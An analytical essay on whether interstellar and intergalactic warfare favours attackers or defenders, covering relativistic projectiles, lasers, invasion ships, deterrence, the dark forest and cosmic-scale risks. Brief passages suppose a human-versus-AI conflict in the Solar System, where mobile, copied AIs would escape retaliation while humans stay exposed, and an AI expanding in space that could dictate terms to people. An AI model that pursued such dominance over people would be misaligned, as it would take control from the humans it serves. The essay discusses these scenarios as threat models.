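An attacker can gain surprise with a fairly modest increase in energy. Going from 90% to 99% of light speed removes more than nine-tenths of the defender's warning time and takes less than five times as much energy, based on the energies given in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*.

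The defender gets the full warning only if it notices the launch, which the attacker could hide among the activity of its galaxy. Millidge expects the defender to place telescopes and radar stations far outside its own galaxy, where a large, fast object would stand out. A station 100,000 light-years out would give about 11,000 years of warning if it spotted a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed, or about 1,000 years at 99%. The defender could also spread clouds of dust along likely routes. At 90% of light speed, hitting a one-microgram grain releases as much energy as 28 kg of TNT, which would damage the projectile and reveal its position.

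The defender then only needs to make the projectile miss. A laser can vaporise a little of the projectile's surface, blinding its sensors and pushing it sideways. The critique objects that this is harder than Millidge suggests. Its example is a million-tonne projectile one light-hour away, moving at 90% of light speed towards a target 100 km in radius. The projectile would arrive in 4,000 seconds, so the defender would have to give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, which the critique says would take about 10²⁰ joules.

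The defender has much less time than that. Light from the projectile takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender, and the laser beam then has to travel out to meet the projectile. When it does, only about 210 seconds remain before impact. The push therefore has to be 19 times as strong, which raises the defender's energy use to about 2 × 10²¹ joules. This correction favours the attacker, but the projectile carries 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker still uses some 60,000 times as much energy as the defender.

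The attacker would probably respond by splitting each projectile into many pieces shortly before impact. Pushing the pieces aside would take the same total energy, because that depends on their total mass, but the defender would have far more objects to find and track. The defence would therefore depend more on its sensors than on its energy supply, and an attacker would want to destroy the sensors first. In Millidge's scenario, the attacker tries to do this by having lasers and projectiles arrive together. Projectiles at 90% of light speed would have to leave 280,000 years before the lasers fired, so a defender that saw them coming would also have time to move its sensors out of the beams' way.

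### Invasion ships

An attacker that wants to take a galaxy, and not only damage it, eventually has to land something there. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints Millidge's argument that this would be very difficult because the attacker's ship would have to slow down. Lasers or other machinery at home can give the ship its starting speed, but nobody at the destination will help it stop.

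If it brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the fuel all the way. For a ship travelling at a fraction β of light speed, with exhaust leaving at speed u, the mass it needs before braking for each kilogram it delivers is

((1 + β) / (1 − β))^(c/2u).

Nuclear fusion could provide an exhaust speed of about a tenth of light speed at best. To slow down from 10% of light speed with that exhaust, a ship must start braking with a total mass of 2.7 kg for each kilogram delivered. At 50% it needs 243 kg, and at 90% about 2.5 million kg. Wiblin's estimate that the equipment for slowing down roughly doubles the load is therefore far too low for a fast ship. Even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would need 4.4 kg at 90% of light speed. The extra mass helps the defender because it forces invaders to travel slowly. A ship from Andromeda travelling at 10% of light speed would take 25 million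 years to arrive, and the defender could have 22.5 million years of warning.

Braking also reveals the ship, because a rocket slows down by firing its exhaust towards its destination. Millidge expects a large fleet to brake this way for thousands of years.

According to the critique, a ship could instead brake with a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags on the thin gas in space and needs no fuel. This is a good answer to the fuel problem, and it helps the attacker. But Millidge had already considered such sails and pointed out that the drag heats the gas, which then glows in every direction. The gas between galaxies is also extremely thin, so the ship would probably do most of its braking after reaching the defender's galaxy.

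A heavier ship glows more brightly as it brakes. A million-tonne ship that slowed from 90% of light speed over a thousand years would release 3.8 × 10¹⁵ watts on average, almost 200 times as much power as humanity uses. A ten-kilogram probe like the one Ivliev describes would release only 38 megawatts, which would be very hard to see from another star, so it might arrive unnoticed if it could brake at all.

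An attacker would still have to build an army from local material without being caught. In Millidge's scenario, the attacker sends self-replicating probes only after it has badly damaged the defender's sensors. The probes then multiply in neglected parts of the galaxy, where they can see targets as they were hundreds or thousands of years ago rather than millions. A defender therefore has to watch its own territory closely, including places where nobody lives.

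### Moving habitats and retaliation

Millidge's ideal defender is a civilisation with no capital to destroy. It would take its stars apart and give the hydrogen to billions of habitats, which would use it as fusion fuel and change their orbits at random. Its factories, sensors and stored minds would all have hidden copies elsewhere. He compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog".

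According to the critique, scattered habitats can't hide because they give off as much waste heat as a Dyson swarm. That is true of the galaxy as a whole, but an attacker can't use a faint glow from everywhere to work out where each habitat will be five million years after the light left it.

Millidge also suggests sheltering important equipment behind a giant black hole, and the critique is mostly right about this idea. Light that passes close to a black hole bends around it, so the sheltered region extends only a few times the black hole's width. Further back, the bent light converges and can make the beam stronger. Losing this shelter helps the attacker, but a defender that can keep moving has little need for it.

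The threat of retaliation is meant to deter attacks that might otherwise succeed. In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) doubts that it would work in space, because a victim might not see an attack coming or know whom to blame. This problem is serious if an attacker quietly steers an asteroid towards a planet. Very fast projectiles are easier to trace because they can hardly turn, so their paths point back to where they came from.

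Retaliation could deter an attack even after a long delay, because the gains from conquest would take at least as long to arrive. An attacker in Andromeda would be safe from retaliation for at least five million years after firing, but a civilisation too impatient to fear punishment that far off would also have little interest in conquest.

Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths after an AI takeover appeared earlier, puts the chance that space is defence-dominant "in most respects" at about 80%. He gave this figure in a comment on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about whether good values could survive competition. He reasons that whoever reaches some resources first can protect them with a small share of those resources, unless an attacker sends far more. The 80% is a personal judgement rather than the result of a model, and it leaves out vacuum decay, a possible way of destroying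 space itself. Carlsmith said in the talk that he often meets people who are sure of defence dominance, and that their confidence surprises him.

Greenblatt also gives what may be the best argument against his own view. The most efficient large structures might be unable to move quickly enough to avoid attack, so a civilisation that wanted to be safe might have to replace them with something less productive. A Dyson swarm has to stay near its star, and a giant computer works best when its parts are close together, because signals between them take time. If scattering to avoid attack halved what a civilisation could do with its galaxy, half the galaxy's value would be lost even if nobody ever attacked.

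That loss falls on the defender but doesn't benefit the attacker, so it needn't make war more attractive. It also gives both sides a reason to agree not to build weapons. Checking such an agreement would be almost impossible, because each side would see the other as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the lasers that carry power around a galaxy in peacetime could also be used to attack. A laser attack gives no warning, so a civilisation couldn't wait for signs of hostility before scattering. Peace between galaxies would therefore probably require each side to stay permanently ready for war.

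### Whether conquest could still pay

If defence is as strong as Millidge thinks, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Wiblin expects the universe to be divided up this way, galaxy by galaxy, during a settlement period that is short by cosmic standards. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by using and defending its own galaxy than by invading its neighbours. Millidge still expects some early wars in galaxies that two groups of settlers reach at about the same time.

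He and Wiblin make an exception for attackers that want to destroy another civilisation for its own sake. Such an attacker might keep up a bombardment for millions of years without expecting to gain any territory. Wiblin thinks an attacker that only wanted the other side to stop doing something could often achieve that with fewer resources by negotiating. A long bombardment would also be visible to other civilisations, which might intervene.

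Carl Shulman was more open to the idea that conquest could be worthwhile when Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), asked him whether attack or defence would have the advantage in space. Shulman agreed that distance helps the defender. Reaching nearly light speed takes enormous energy, a grain of dust can destroy an arriving craft at that speed, and an attacker can send much less material than the defender already has. But a star releases its energy over billions of years. If an attack used a thousand years of one star's output and captured another star for a billion years, the attacker would gain a million times the energy it used, even if most of the energy in the attack was wasted.

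This separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Defence may take much less energy than attack without taking so little that conquest is a waste. Suppose the attacker has to spend R joules for each joule the defender spends. The defender uses a share f of its galaxy's output on a war that lasts W years, and a victorious attacker could then use the galaxy for T years. If the attacker were certain to win, the war would pay for itself when

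R × f × W < T.

If the war lasts five million years, the prize lasts a billion years and the defender devotes 1% of its output to defence, conquest is a loss only if R is at least 20,000. The estimate of 60,000 for deflecting projectiles is only three times that, and it covers just one kind of weapon. If the defender devoted only 0.1% of its output, R would have to be at least 200,000. A ten-to-one advantage would fit the usual meaning of defence-dominant, but it wouldn't stop a patient attacker that was confident of winning.

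The defender could also adopt a strategy that Shulman compares to scorched earth. If it can release a star's energy quickly, perhaps by feeding the star into a black hole, it can use most of what the attacker hoped to capture to fight back. This shortens T and increases f in the formula. Whether anyone can use up stars so quickly depends on future technology, and Shulman told Patel that he didn't know whether attack or defence would win in the end.

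### Unequal rivals

The critique's broadest objection is that Millidge assumes two equal civilisations and concludes that neither can beat the other, when real rivals may be very unequal. Kurzgesagt, the science video channel, notes that humans went from steam engines to supercomputers in about 250 years, or 0.1% of the time our species has existed. A species like ours that had evolved 0.1% earlier could be as far ahead of us as we are of the people who built the first steam engines.

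This objection is weaker if both sides have reached the limits of technology, as Olson's model assumes, because even a million-year head start then stops mattering. Millidge also accepts that an unprepared civilisation would be vulnerable, and expects a strong attacker to destroy a young one easily, especially if most of its industry is around stars.

Differences in size would last longer. A civilisation that owned a thousand galaxies could outspend the owner of one by a thousand to one while using the same share of its income. With R at 60,000, it couldn't overwhelm a defender that spent all its income, but by spending all of its own it could overwhelm one that spent less than about 1.7%. Whether the war was worth fighting would still depend on the formula above, because having more galaxies doesn't make another one more valuable.

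Humanity today is the clearest case of a civilisation that defence dominance doesn't protect, because everyone lives on a planet whose path is easy to predict. Wiblin thinks aliens are unlikely to notice and destroy Earth in the next thousand years, because none has done so in the past billion. That is weak evidence about how they would react to industry, which has existed here for only about two centuries. A better reason is the speed of light, since a civilisation would have to be within about 600 light-years to see signs of industry and hit Earth with a laser in the next thousand years.

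### Shorter distances

The advantage of defence gets smaller as rivals get closer. Millidge still thinks defence would have a slight edge between neighbouring stars, but much less than between galaxies. An attacker at Proxima Centauri would be aiming with information that is 8.5 years old by the time the beam arrives. If its laser had the power of one Sun, a habitat near the Sun would have to change its speed unpredictably by about 1.1 km per second every 8.5 years to be as safe as the earlier habitat was from 10³⁵ watts. With a very good fusion engine, it could keep this up for about 150,000 years before using half its mass. The habitat avoiding Andromeda's lasers could continue for more than three trillion years.

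Projectiles also arrive with far less warning. One launched from Proxima Centauri at 99% of light speed would give the defender 16 days' warning, and only if the defender noticed the launch.

Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in orbit around Earth. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that governments wrongly assume attackers do, and that this belief is driving an arms race. Others argue that whoever attacks first has the upper hand, because defenders in orbit have no cover or fortified positions. Governments that believe this are in the position of Fearon's gunslingers.

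In a conflict between humans and AIs in the Solar System, the same physics could favour the AIs in both attack and defence. AIs could live in small machines that kept moving, with copies in many places. Most humans would still be on Earth, which can't move out of the way. The AIs might then be hard to destroy and have little reason to fear retaliation, while humans would remain as exposed as they are now. Humans would gain the protection Millidge describes only if they had many outposts before a rival was strong enough to attack.

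If a settled galaxy is almost impossible to take, the years before settlement also matter more. A group that failed to claim territory early might never get another chance, so it would have more to fear from a rival about to pull ahead than if it could conquer territory later. Secure borders between galaxies could therefore give groups on Earth a stronger reason to fight over who gets to leave.

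## The case that spreading out would bring more war

In Millidge's war between galaxies, each side acts as a single civilisation with one policy. Pessimists doubt that any civilisation could stay united while it spread. They expect settlers on different worlds to become separate powers that could do each other enormous harm, with no government strong enough to keep order among them.

### Colonies that nobody can govern

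The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that people living on several worlds would be in an anarchy "highly prone to total war". According to Cody Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), he is writing about the Solar System because he thinks settling other stars is infeasible. Settlers on Mars or in space stations would have to adapt their bodies and habits to survive, and after some generations they would have little in common with people on Earth. They would also want to move asteroids for their materials, and anyone who can move an asteroid can aim it at a planet. Deudney fears that this threat could lead people on Earth to accept a worldwide totalitarian government. He wants humanity to put off settling space for at least a few centuries.

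He puts the power of such "planetoid bombs" at millions of times that of all nuclear weapons, which is true only of very large ones. The world's nuclear weapons have a total yield of about 6.5 gigatons of TNT, according to Janne Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between stars. An asteroid hitting Earth at 20 km/s would have to be 50 km across to release a million times that much energy, but even one a kilometre across would release about eight times as much as all those weapons.

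Fenwick objects that keeping everyone on Earth would itself take a great deal of coercion, which Deudney hardly discusses. Deudney also says little about AI, though he worries that a distant colony could build a dangerous one and Earth couldn't prevent it. A critique in The Space Review notes that France and Germany always share a border, while the distance from Earth to Mars varies more than sevenfold. Nobody knows how politics would work between neighbours whose distance changes that much, and Deudney doesn't adapt his theory to account for it.

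Phil Torres extends the argument to other stars in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). He says natural selection and technology would turn settlers into many species, with different minds, languages and religions. Some species might doubt that others were conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them. Each species would arm itself in case the rest were hostile, and the rest would take this as preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can cause a war that nobody wanted.

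The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people escape this kind of fear by accepting a ruler, which he called a Leviathan, strong enough to punish anyone who attacks. Torres argues that no Leviathan could work between stars, because help would come far too late. Deterrence would fail too, because with billions of species a victim might never find out who had attacked, and attackers tend to get new weapons before defenders can counter them.

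*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post about Torres's work, points out that this reasoning shows only that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war. Even if peace needs a Leviathan and nobody can build one, war may still be unlikely. The post also argues that isolation should make conflict rarer, because colonies that share no resources and seldom talk have little to quarrel about, and people may not care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

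That is a good reply to the idea that colonies would fight over resources, but a weaker one to the idea that they would fight out of fear, since a colony might care a lot about a neighbour whose weapons could reach it. Still, countries on Earth have no Leviathan above them either, and most pairs of countries are at peace most of the time. Torres answers that democracy and trade help explain this, and that neither is guaranteed between stars.

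### What signal delay changes

If Mars became ungovernable, the reason would more likely be that its people no longer needed anything from Earth than that messages took too long to reach them. An essay in The Space Review argues that even the communication delay to Mars would force anyone giving orders to guess what will have happened by the time the orders arrive. But European governments ran overseas empires for centuries by letters that took months.

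The delay matters much more between stars. In Torres's example, a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 82 years to reach the star Gliese 581, 20.4 light-years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to get back.

Slow news can also cause fighting directly. In January 1815, British and American armies fought at New Orleans two weeks after their diplomats had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because word of it hadn't crossed the Atlantic. Slow news would also weaken arms control. Suppose two colonies 20 light-years apart agree to keep small arsenals, and one of them secretly starts doubling its arsenal every two years. By the time the other sees the first sign of cheating, the cheat has a thousand times as many weapons as it promised. The commitment problem is worse between distant colonies than on Earth, because neither side can check in time whether the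 other is keeping its word.

### Settlers that are copies of each other

The divergence Torres describes is mostly biological and cultural, and AI settlers might avoid it. Jordan Stone, in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), suggests sending the same AI systems to every star, so that they all do roughly the same thing, and updating them centrally.

Software is easy to copy accurately, so an AI's written goals could pass through a billion generations without a wrong character. A machine can check each copy by comparing its 256-bit checksum, a number that depends on every part of a file, with the original's. A random error would leave the checksum unchanged only about once in 10⁷⁷ times, so settlers could find and replace almost any damaged copy.

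Identical goals don't guarantee peace, however. Two copies of an AI would have nothing to fight over if they wanted as many paperclips as possible, no matter who made them, but they would be rivals if each wanted to own as much as possible itself.

Copies could also drift apart as they learned. A settler would need to learn to cope well with a new star system, but learning may lead it to interpret its goal differently from other copies. The checksum would catch random errors in the goal's wording, but not differences in how settlers understood it. Stone adds that a central source of updates would be a single point of failure, because anyone who captured it could change every settler at once.

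### The dark forest

Civilisations that have never met could be dangerous to each other even without drift. In Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, civilisations are like armed hunters in a dark wood who shoot at anything they hear. No civilisation can know what another intends, or what intentions the other attributes to it. Technology can also advance so fast that a weaker neighbour may have become the stronger side by the time a message or ship reaches it. The characters conclude that a civilisation's only safe course is to hide and to destroy any others it finds.

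The argument can be put as a game. Civilisation A has found civilisation B and must either strike or wait. Let u be the chance that B is hostile by nature, and z the chance that a peaceful B would attack anyway out of fear. Suppose that any attack by B would destroy A. If A strikes first, let r be the chance that it dies as a result, because someone strikes back. A civilisation that cares only about survival will strike if

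r < u + (1 − u)z.

In the novel a strike is silent and certain to succeed, so r is zero and even the slightest doubt about B is enough to justify striking. B can reason the same way, and once A realises this, it has to assume that even a peaceful B is likely to attack. So z rises towards 1 and the case for striking gets stronger. Two civilisations that both want to be left alone could destroy each other this way.

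An expansionist civilisation would struggle to hide, since a Dyson swarm gives off as much heat as the star inside it. It would have to rely on striking first, so the argument depends heavily on whether r is close to zero.

### Why an attacker could never be sure

Korhonen thinks r would be far too high. He first argues that a civilisation so advanced that B could never hurt it gains no safety by destroying B. A civilisation that does fear B must think B could seriously harm it, now or later, so it must also fear B's retaliation.

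To escape punishment, the attacker has to find every important target, hit them all hard enough, destroy B's ability to recover and strike back, and avoid provoking anyone else. If these have probabilities p₁ to p₄, the chance of punishment is

1 − p₁p₂p₃p₄.

An attacker that is 95% sure of each of the four still faces an 18.5% chance of punishment, and one that is 90% sure faces 34%. To get the risk below 1%, it would have to be about 99.75% sure of each. Outposts make punishment even harder to avoid. An attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each of a thousand independent outposts would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

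Korhonen compares these risks with the Cold War, when some American planners wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had enough nuclear weapons to threaten the United States. One modern study assumes that being able to destroy ten cities is enough to deter either the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's people. Korhonen infers that threatening between 1% and 10% of everything an attacker has might be enough to deter it.

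The attacker's information would also be very old. Even if the Galaxy had a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, and the information would be at least 400 years old when the weapon arrived. An economy that grew 3% a year would become about 140,000 times larger in that time. The leap in technology that is the reason to fear B in the novel would therefore also make B hard to kill.

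A few survivors might be enough to bring revenge. Korhonen says that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would become seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years at that rate, and 700 would require 2% growth, but either is short for a civilisation trying to make itself safe for millions of years. Unlike the superpowers, survivors wouldn't need to keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, because any reply would take decades or centuries to arrive. That removes much of the risk of accidental war.

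Torres thinks a crowded galaxy would weaken deterrence, because an attacker could hide among many suspects. Korhonen thinks it would strengthen deterrence, because more civilisations would witness an attack and some might decide to destroy the attacker before it turned on them. He also suggests that advanced civilisations might set out decoys that look like young, helpless ones, to see who attacks them. An attacker that suspected this would have to be wary of easy targets.

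These risks can make waiting the better choice, but they don't guarantee peace. Suppose 5% of civilisations are hostile by nature and A has an 18.5% chance of dying if it strikes first. A should then wait unless it thinks a peaceful B is more than 14% likely to attack out of fear. If striking first carries a 34% chance of death, that threshold rises to 31%. Either peace or mutual terror can last if both sides expect it.

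Korhonen's percentages are probably too high, however, because they treat every failure as leading to punishment. Survivors might be too weak to strike back, or too frightened of drawing attention. If only one failure in ten led to the attacker's destruction, an attacker that was 95% sure each step would succeed would face a less than 2% risk of being destroyed. A 5% chance that B was hostile would then be enough to justify a strike.

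The reply also applies only to civilisations that have somewhere to survive an attack. Humanity has no outposts yet, though Korhonen thinks it could have a permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200 years. He can't rule out attackers who kill for ideological reasons and accept the risk. But a very old and hostile civilisation would have had time to station machines at every star, and it would have been foolish to delay an attack until people had built radio telescopes. Earth's survival is therefore some evidence that no such civilisation is nearby.

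### Battles in a simulated galaxy

For their student research project, *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024) simulated what happens when expanding civilisations fight whenever they meet. Their model places 200 habitable planets at random on a flat disc and uses three linked equations to track each inhabited planet's population, environment and technology. A planet sends colonists to its nearest neighbour once it has enough people and technology and some time has passed since its last expedition. Each planet can send only a limited number of expeditions.

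If the colonists find the planet occupied, the two sides fight according to a model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester. Each army shrinks at a rate equal to the other's size multiplied by the other's fighting effectiveness, which depends on technology:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Here R and G are the sizes of the red and green armies, and r and g are how effectively they fight. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared size wins. In the paper's example, 3,000 red fighters with an effectiveness of 0.1 meet 2,000 green ones with an effectiveness of 0.3. The product is 900,000 for red and 1.2 million for green, so green wins, with 1,000 fighters left.

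Every run with two civilisations ended in one of three ways. When they started at about the same time, each ended up with roughly half the galaxy. When one started slightly earlier, it either wiped out the other or left it with a few planets. A lone civilisation needed at least three expeditions per planet to colonise the whole galaxy, and even then it later shrank and left large gaps unless there was no limit on expeditions.

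In Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer's simulation, the small civilisation survived because the large one had run out of expeditions or had no suitable planets nearby. They suggest that its survival supports the "zoo hypothesis", in which advanced civilisations know about younger ones and choose to leave them alone, but no civilisation in the model chooses to spare another.

The model also leaves out everything the pessimists and Korhonen disagree about. In it, all of a civilisation's planets share new technology instantly, its colonies never rebel, and nobody bargains or fears retaliation. The paper doesn't report how often each ending occurred, but it shows that even when war is automatic, a small head start can lead to very different results.

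### One disaster is enough

Stone has a different reason to fear a galaxy with many independent powers. Stone's 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* discusses disasters that might start in one place and spread to every star, including hostile self-replicating probes, a hostile superintelligence and the decay of empty space. If any such disaster is possible, a single reckless or malicious group could cause it. Stone thinks the most likely culprit would be someone who wanted to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

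Let p be the chance that one independent settlement sets off such a disaster in a century. With n settlements, the chance that at least one does so within t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

For any fixed p above zero, this approaches 100% as the number of settlements and centuries grows. In a comment on the essay, Toby Ord combined this danger with the benefit of backups. He supposed that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so humanity ends only if all planets fail in the same century or one of them causes a galaxy-wide disaster.

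| Settled planets | Chance that humanity ends in a given century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

In this example, a civilisation is safest with six planets. Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, but they show how the first few outposts can make a civilisation much safer while the millionth makes it less safe. To keep the total risk to 1% per century across 100 billion settled stars, the risk from each star would have to be below one in ten trillion.

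Going from "possible" to "almost certain" requires two more assumptions. One is that physics allows the disaster. If there is a 50% chance that it doesn't, adding settlements can't raise the risk above 50%. Stone now puts the chance that any of these disasters is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

The other assumption is that the risk doesn't fall over time. Suppose a whole galaxy's risk starts at one in a thousand per century and falls by 1% each century. The risks add up to 0.1 over all future time, so the galaxy has about a 90% chance of never having the disaster. Ord has long argued that a civilisation needs this kind of steady improvement to survive indefinitely. He also doubts that larger populations would add as much risk as more settlements, since a well-governed star system need not be as dangerous as its most irresponsible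 citizen.

Several readers thought defenders could handle most of the threats on the list. Lukas Finnveden argued that a high-tech civilisation could watch for hostile probes and destroy them before they became too powerful. Stone disagreed in 2025, saying that attackers always win in the end, but wrote in 2026 that basic physics probably favours defence. An advantage for defence would make self-replicating weapons much less worrying, but it would not help with disasters for which no defence exists.

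Stone proposes ensuring that settlers are weak, few or alike, any of which would reduce the danger. A civilisation could limit how many stars anyone may own, or build monitors into everyone's machinery. It could use distant stars only for energy, or let people live in virtual worlds where they couldn't affect anything outside. Another commenter suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law, which would avoid the delay in calling for help. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues in *The Case Against the Stars* (2026) that nobody should start irreversible colonisation until safeguards against suffering are proven.

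All these plans require giving somebody great power over everyone else, which Stone admits could lead to tyranny. The plans would also have to be in place before the settlers leave, because nobody could be sure of catching them afterwards.

### Vacuum decay

The most extreme disaster on Stone's list is vacuum decay. In physics, a vacuum is the state of space with no particles in it, and it may not be the lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a region of space could in principle drop to a lower one. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the change would spread at almost light speed and destroy everything it reached by altering the laws of physics there.

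Physicists don't know whether this can happen. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) explains that the answer depends on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. If today's standard theory of particles holds at extremely high energies, space is completely stable only if that mass is below about 171.5 GeV (a unit of particle mass), with an uncertainty of 0.4 GeV. The average of published measurements is too close to this limit to settle the question, while one other estimate is well above it. Undiscovered particles could also change the answer.

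Even if the vacuum can decay, it is expected to take far longer than the present age of the universe to do so naturally. Natural particle collisions have also been much more energetic than any that people have produced, and they have not triggered decay in billions of years.

Stone put the chance that some future technology could cause vacuum decay at 50%, relying partly on the survey of physicists. Finnveden replied that respondents gave 50% to decay being possible in principle, and a much lower figure to anyone being able to trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics allow. That doesn't follow. Finnveden pointed out that physics allows black holes heavier than all the matter in the observable universe, but nobody could collect enough matter to make one.

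Vacuum decay would be useless for conquest, since it would destroy both the attacker and the prize. It could appeal only to someone who wanted everything to end, or who hoped to get their way by threatening it. Distance within the Galaxy would give no protection, and any warning would arrive only shortly before the decay did. Only the expansion of space would stop it, at the edge of the reachable universe. Expansion would eventually separate a civilisation spread over billions of light-years into groups that could no longer harm one another, but this would take more than 100 billion years.

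### Waste without battles

Expanding civilisations could lose most of what they hoped to gain even without fighting. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) treats colonisation as a process of selection. Some settlers stop to enjoy the resources they find, while others immediately use them to send out more and faster ships. The second group reaches the next empty site first, and its descendants do the same. After many rounds, the people at the frontier are descended from those who used up the most resources to keep moving, whatever the first settlers wanted.

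In a simple example, two civilisations race for an empty galaxy worth 2 to whichever gets it. Each starts with resources worth 1 and can burn 0.9 of them to travel slightly faster.

| | Rival doesn't burn | Rival burns |
|---|---|---|
| You don't burn | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| You burn | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The figures show what each civilisation ends up with, assuming that equally fast civilisations share the prize. A civilisation gains 0.1 by burning, whatever its rival does. If both burn for this reason, each finishes with 1.1 instead of the 2 it would have had if neither burned.

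In his 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic and is fairly hopeful about it, because everyone would prefer an agreement to go slower. He is more worried about what he calls locusts, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and because they don't mind the burning, they would have no reason to accept a deal to stop. At half of light speed, a 1% increase in speed would get them to Andromeda about 50,000 years sooner.

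Civilisations with other aims could usually match a greedy rival by copying everything it does to gain resources, then using those resources for something better. Carlsmith, using Paul Christiano's term, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption fails against locusts, because anyone who burned as much as they do would have nothing left to use. It could also fail if good people refused to lie, had fragile humans to protect, or stopped to think about whether they were doing harm.

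How much a race would waste depends on whether burning more energy keeps making ships faster, and near light speed it hardly does. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed cuts travel time by less than 1%. Launching a kilogram at the higher speed takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules, so one second of the Milky Way's starlight could launch about 20 quadrillion tonnes if none of the energy were lost. Civilisations racing with lightweight probes would therefore have no reason to use up a galaxy's resources. The waste would be serious only if much heavier ships had an advantage, perhaps because they could carry enough fuel to slow down, or could settle faster on arrival.

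Carlsmith thinks a universe of locusts could be bad enough that civilisations should prevent locusts from arising or growing powerful. He isn't sure it would be worthless, because locusts would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. Preventing them could mean limits on who may reproduce, settle new places or develop new technology, and he finds this kind of control frightening too.

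### The case against building empires

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks advanced civilisations would avoid most of these dangers by not expanding much. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps claiming new stars, with a "city-state", which stays close to home and tries to make better use of what it has. He regards Hanson's race as close to a proof that expansion is absurd. He argues that if people can already see where it leads, wiser civilisations will choose another path early on.

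Much of his case is about motives. Living things spread because natural selection favoured those that did. A civilisation of machines or uploaded minds has no genes to pass on, so it needn't inherit the urge to fill every available space. It would also have a practical reason to stay compact, because a scattered civilisation can't think or act as one. Light crosses a Dyson swarm the width of Earth's orbit in 17 minutes, but takes a century to cross a territory 100 light-years wide.

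A civilisation needn't leave home to get more energy either. The fusion that powers stars turns less than 1% of their mass into usable energy. Ćirković says the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much. Learning to use it would give a civilisation as much extra energy as conquering nine more stars like its own. Conquest would also be expensive, and he thinks Spain and Portugal lost more than they gained from their empires. An army large enough to take other stars could later turn on the citizens who had paid for it.

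Ćirković still supports space settlement. In his reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he calls the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed" and worries that such arguments could delay a good future in space. A civilisation can settle a few star systems without trying to control the Galaxy.

His argument about motives is more convincing for a typical civilisation than for all of them. People could build an AI whose goal requires ever more resources, so the wish to expand need not come from natural selection. Such an AI could use its first star more efficiently and still benefit from a second. As Olson argued, even if nearly all civilisations stay at home, the few that expand will end up with almost everything.

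Ćirković mentions that efficient city-states might join together to contain a would-be empire. They would have to notice it early. If an empire started with one star and doubled its number of stars every thousand years, neighbours that waited 10,000 years would face an opponent with about a thousand stars.

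## How fast an industry could leave Earth, and whether the first to leave wins

Ćirković's city-states would have thousands of years to notice an empire and join forces against it, but rivals within the Solar System might have only months. An industry in space that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year, so a rival that waited that long to respond would probably be too late.

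Fast growth has two opposite effects on the risk of war. The sooner AIs move their industry off Earth, the less land and energy they take from people, and the less there is to fight over. This supports Schmidhuber's view. But an AI that grows quickly in space could soon dictate terms to everyone it left behind, so people who expected this would have a reason to attack before its first outpost was working.

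### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best-known timetable. They argue that spreading to other galaxies is fairly easy, which makes it more puzzling that no aliens have reached ours. Their plan is to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power mines and electromagnetic launchers, which throw material into space. Factories turn the material into solar collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to run more mines and launchers.

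Besides full automation and the size of the first array, the plan depends on four assumptions:

- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off Mercury, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes on processing and losses.
- Turning material into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of the planet's mass is suitable for collectors.

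Sunlight near Mercury is about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors supplies 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power lifts about a million tonnes of material a year. Half of that material, at 3.9 kg per square metre, makes 135 square kilometres of new collectors. Each square kilometre therefore leads to another 135 for every year it operates, after a five-year delay.

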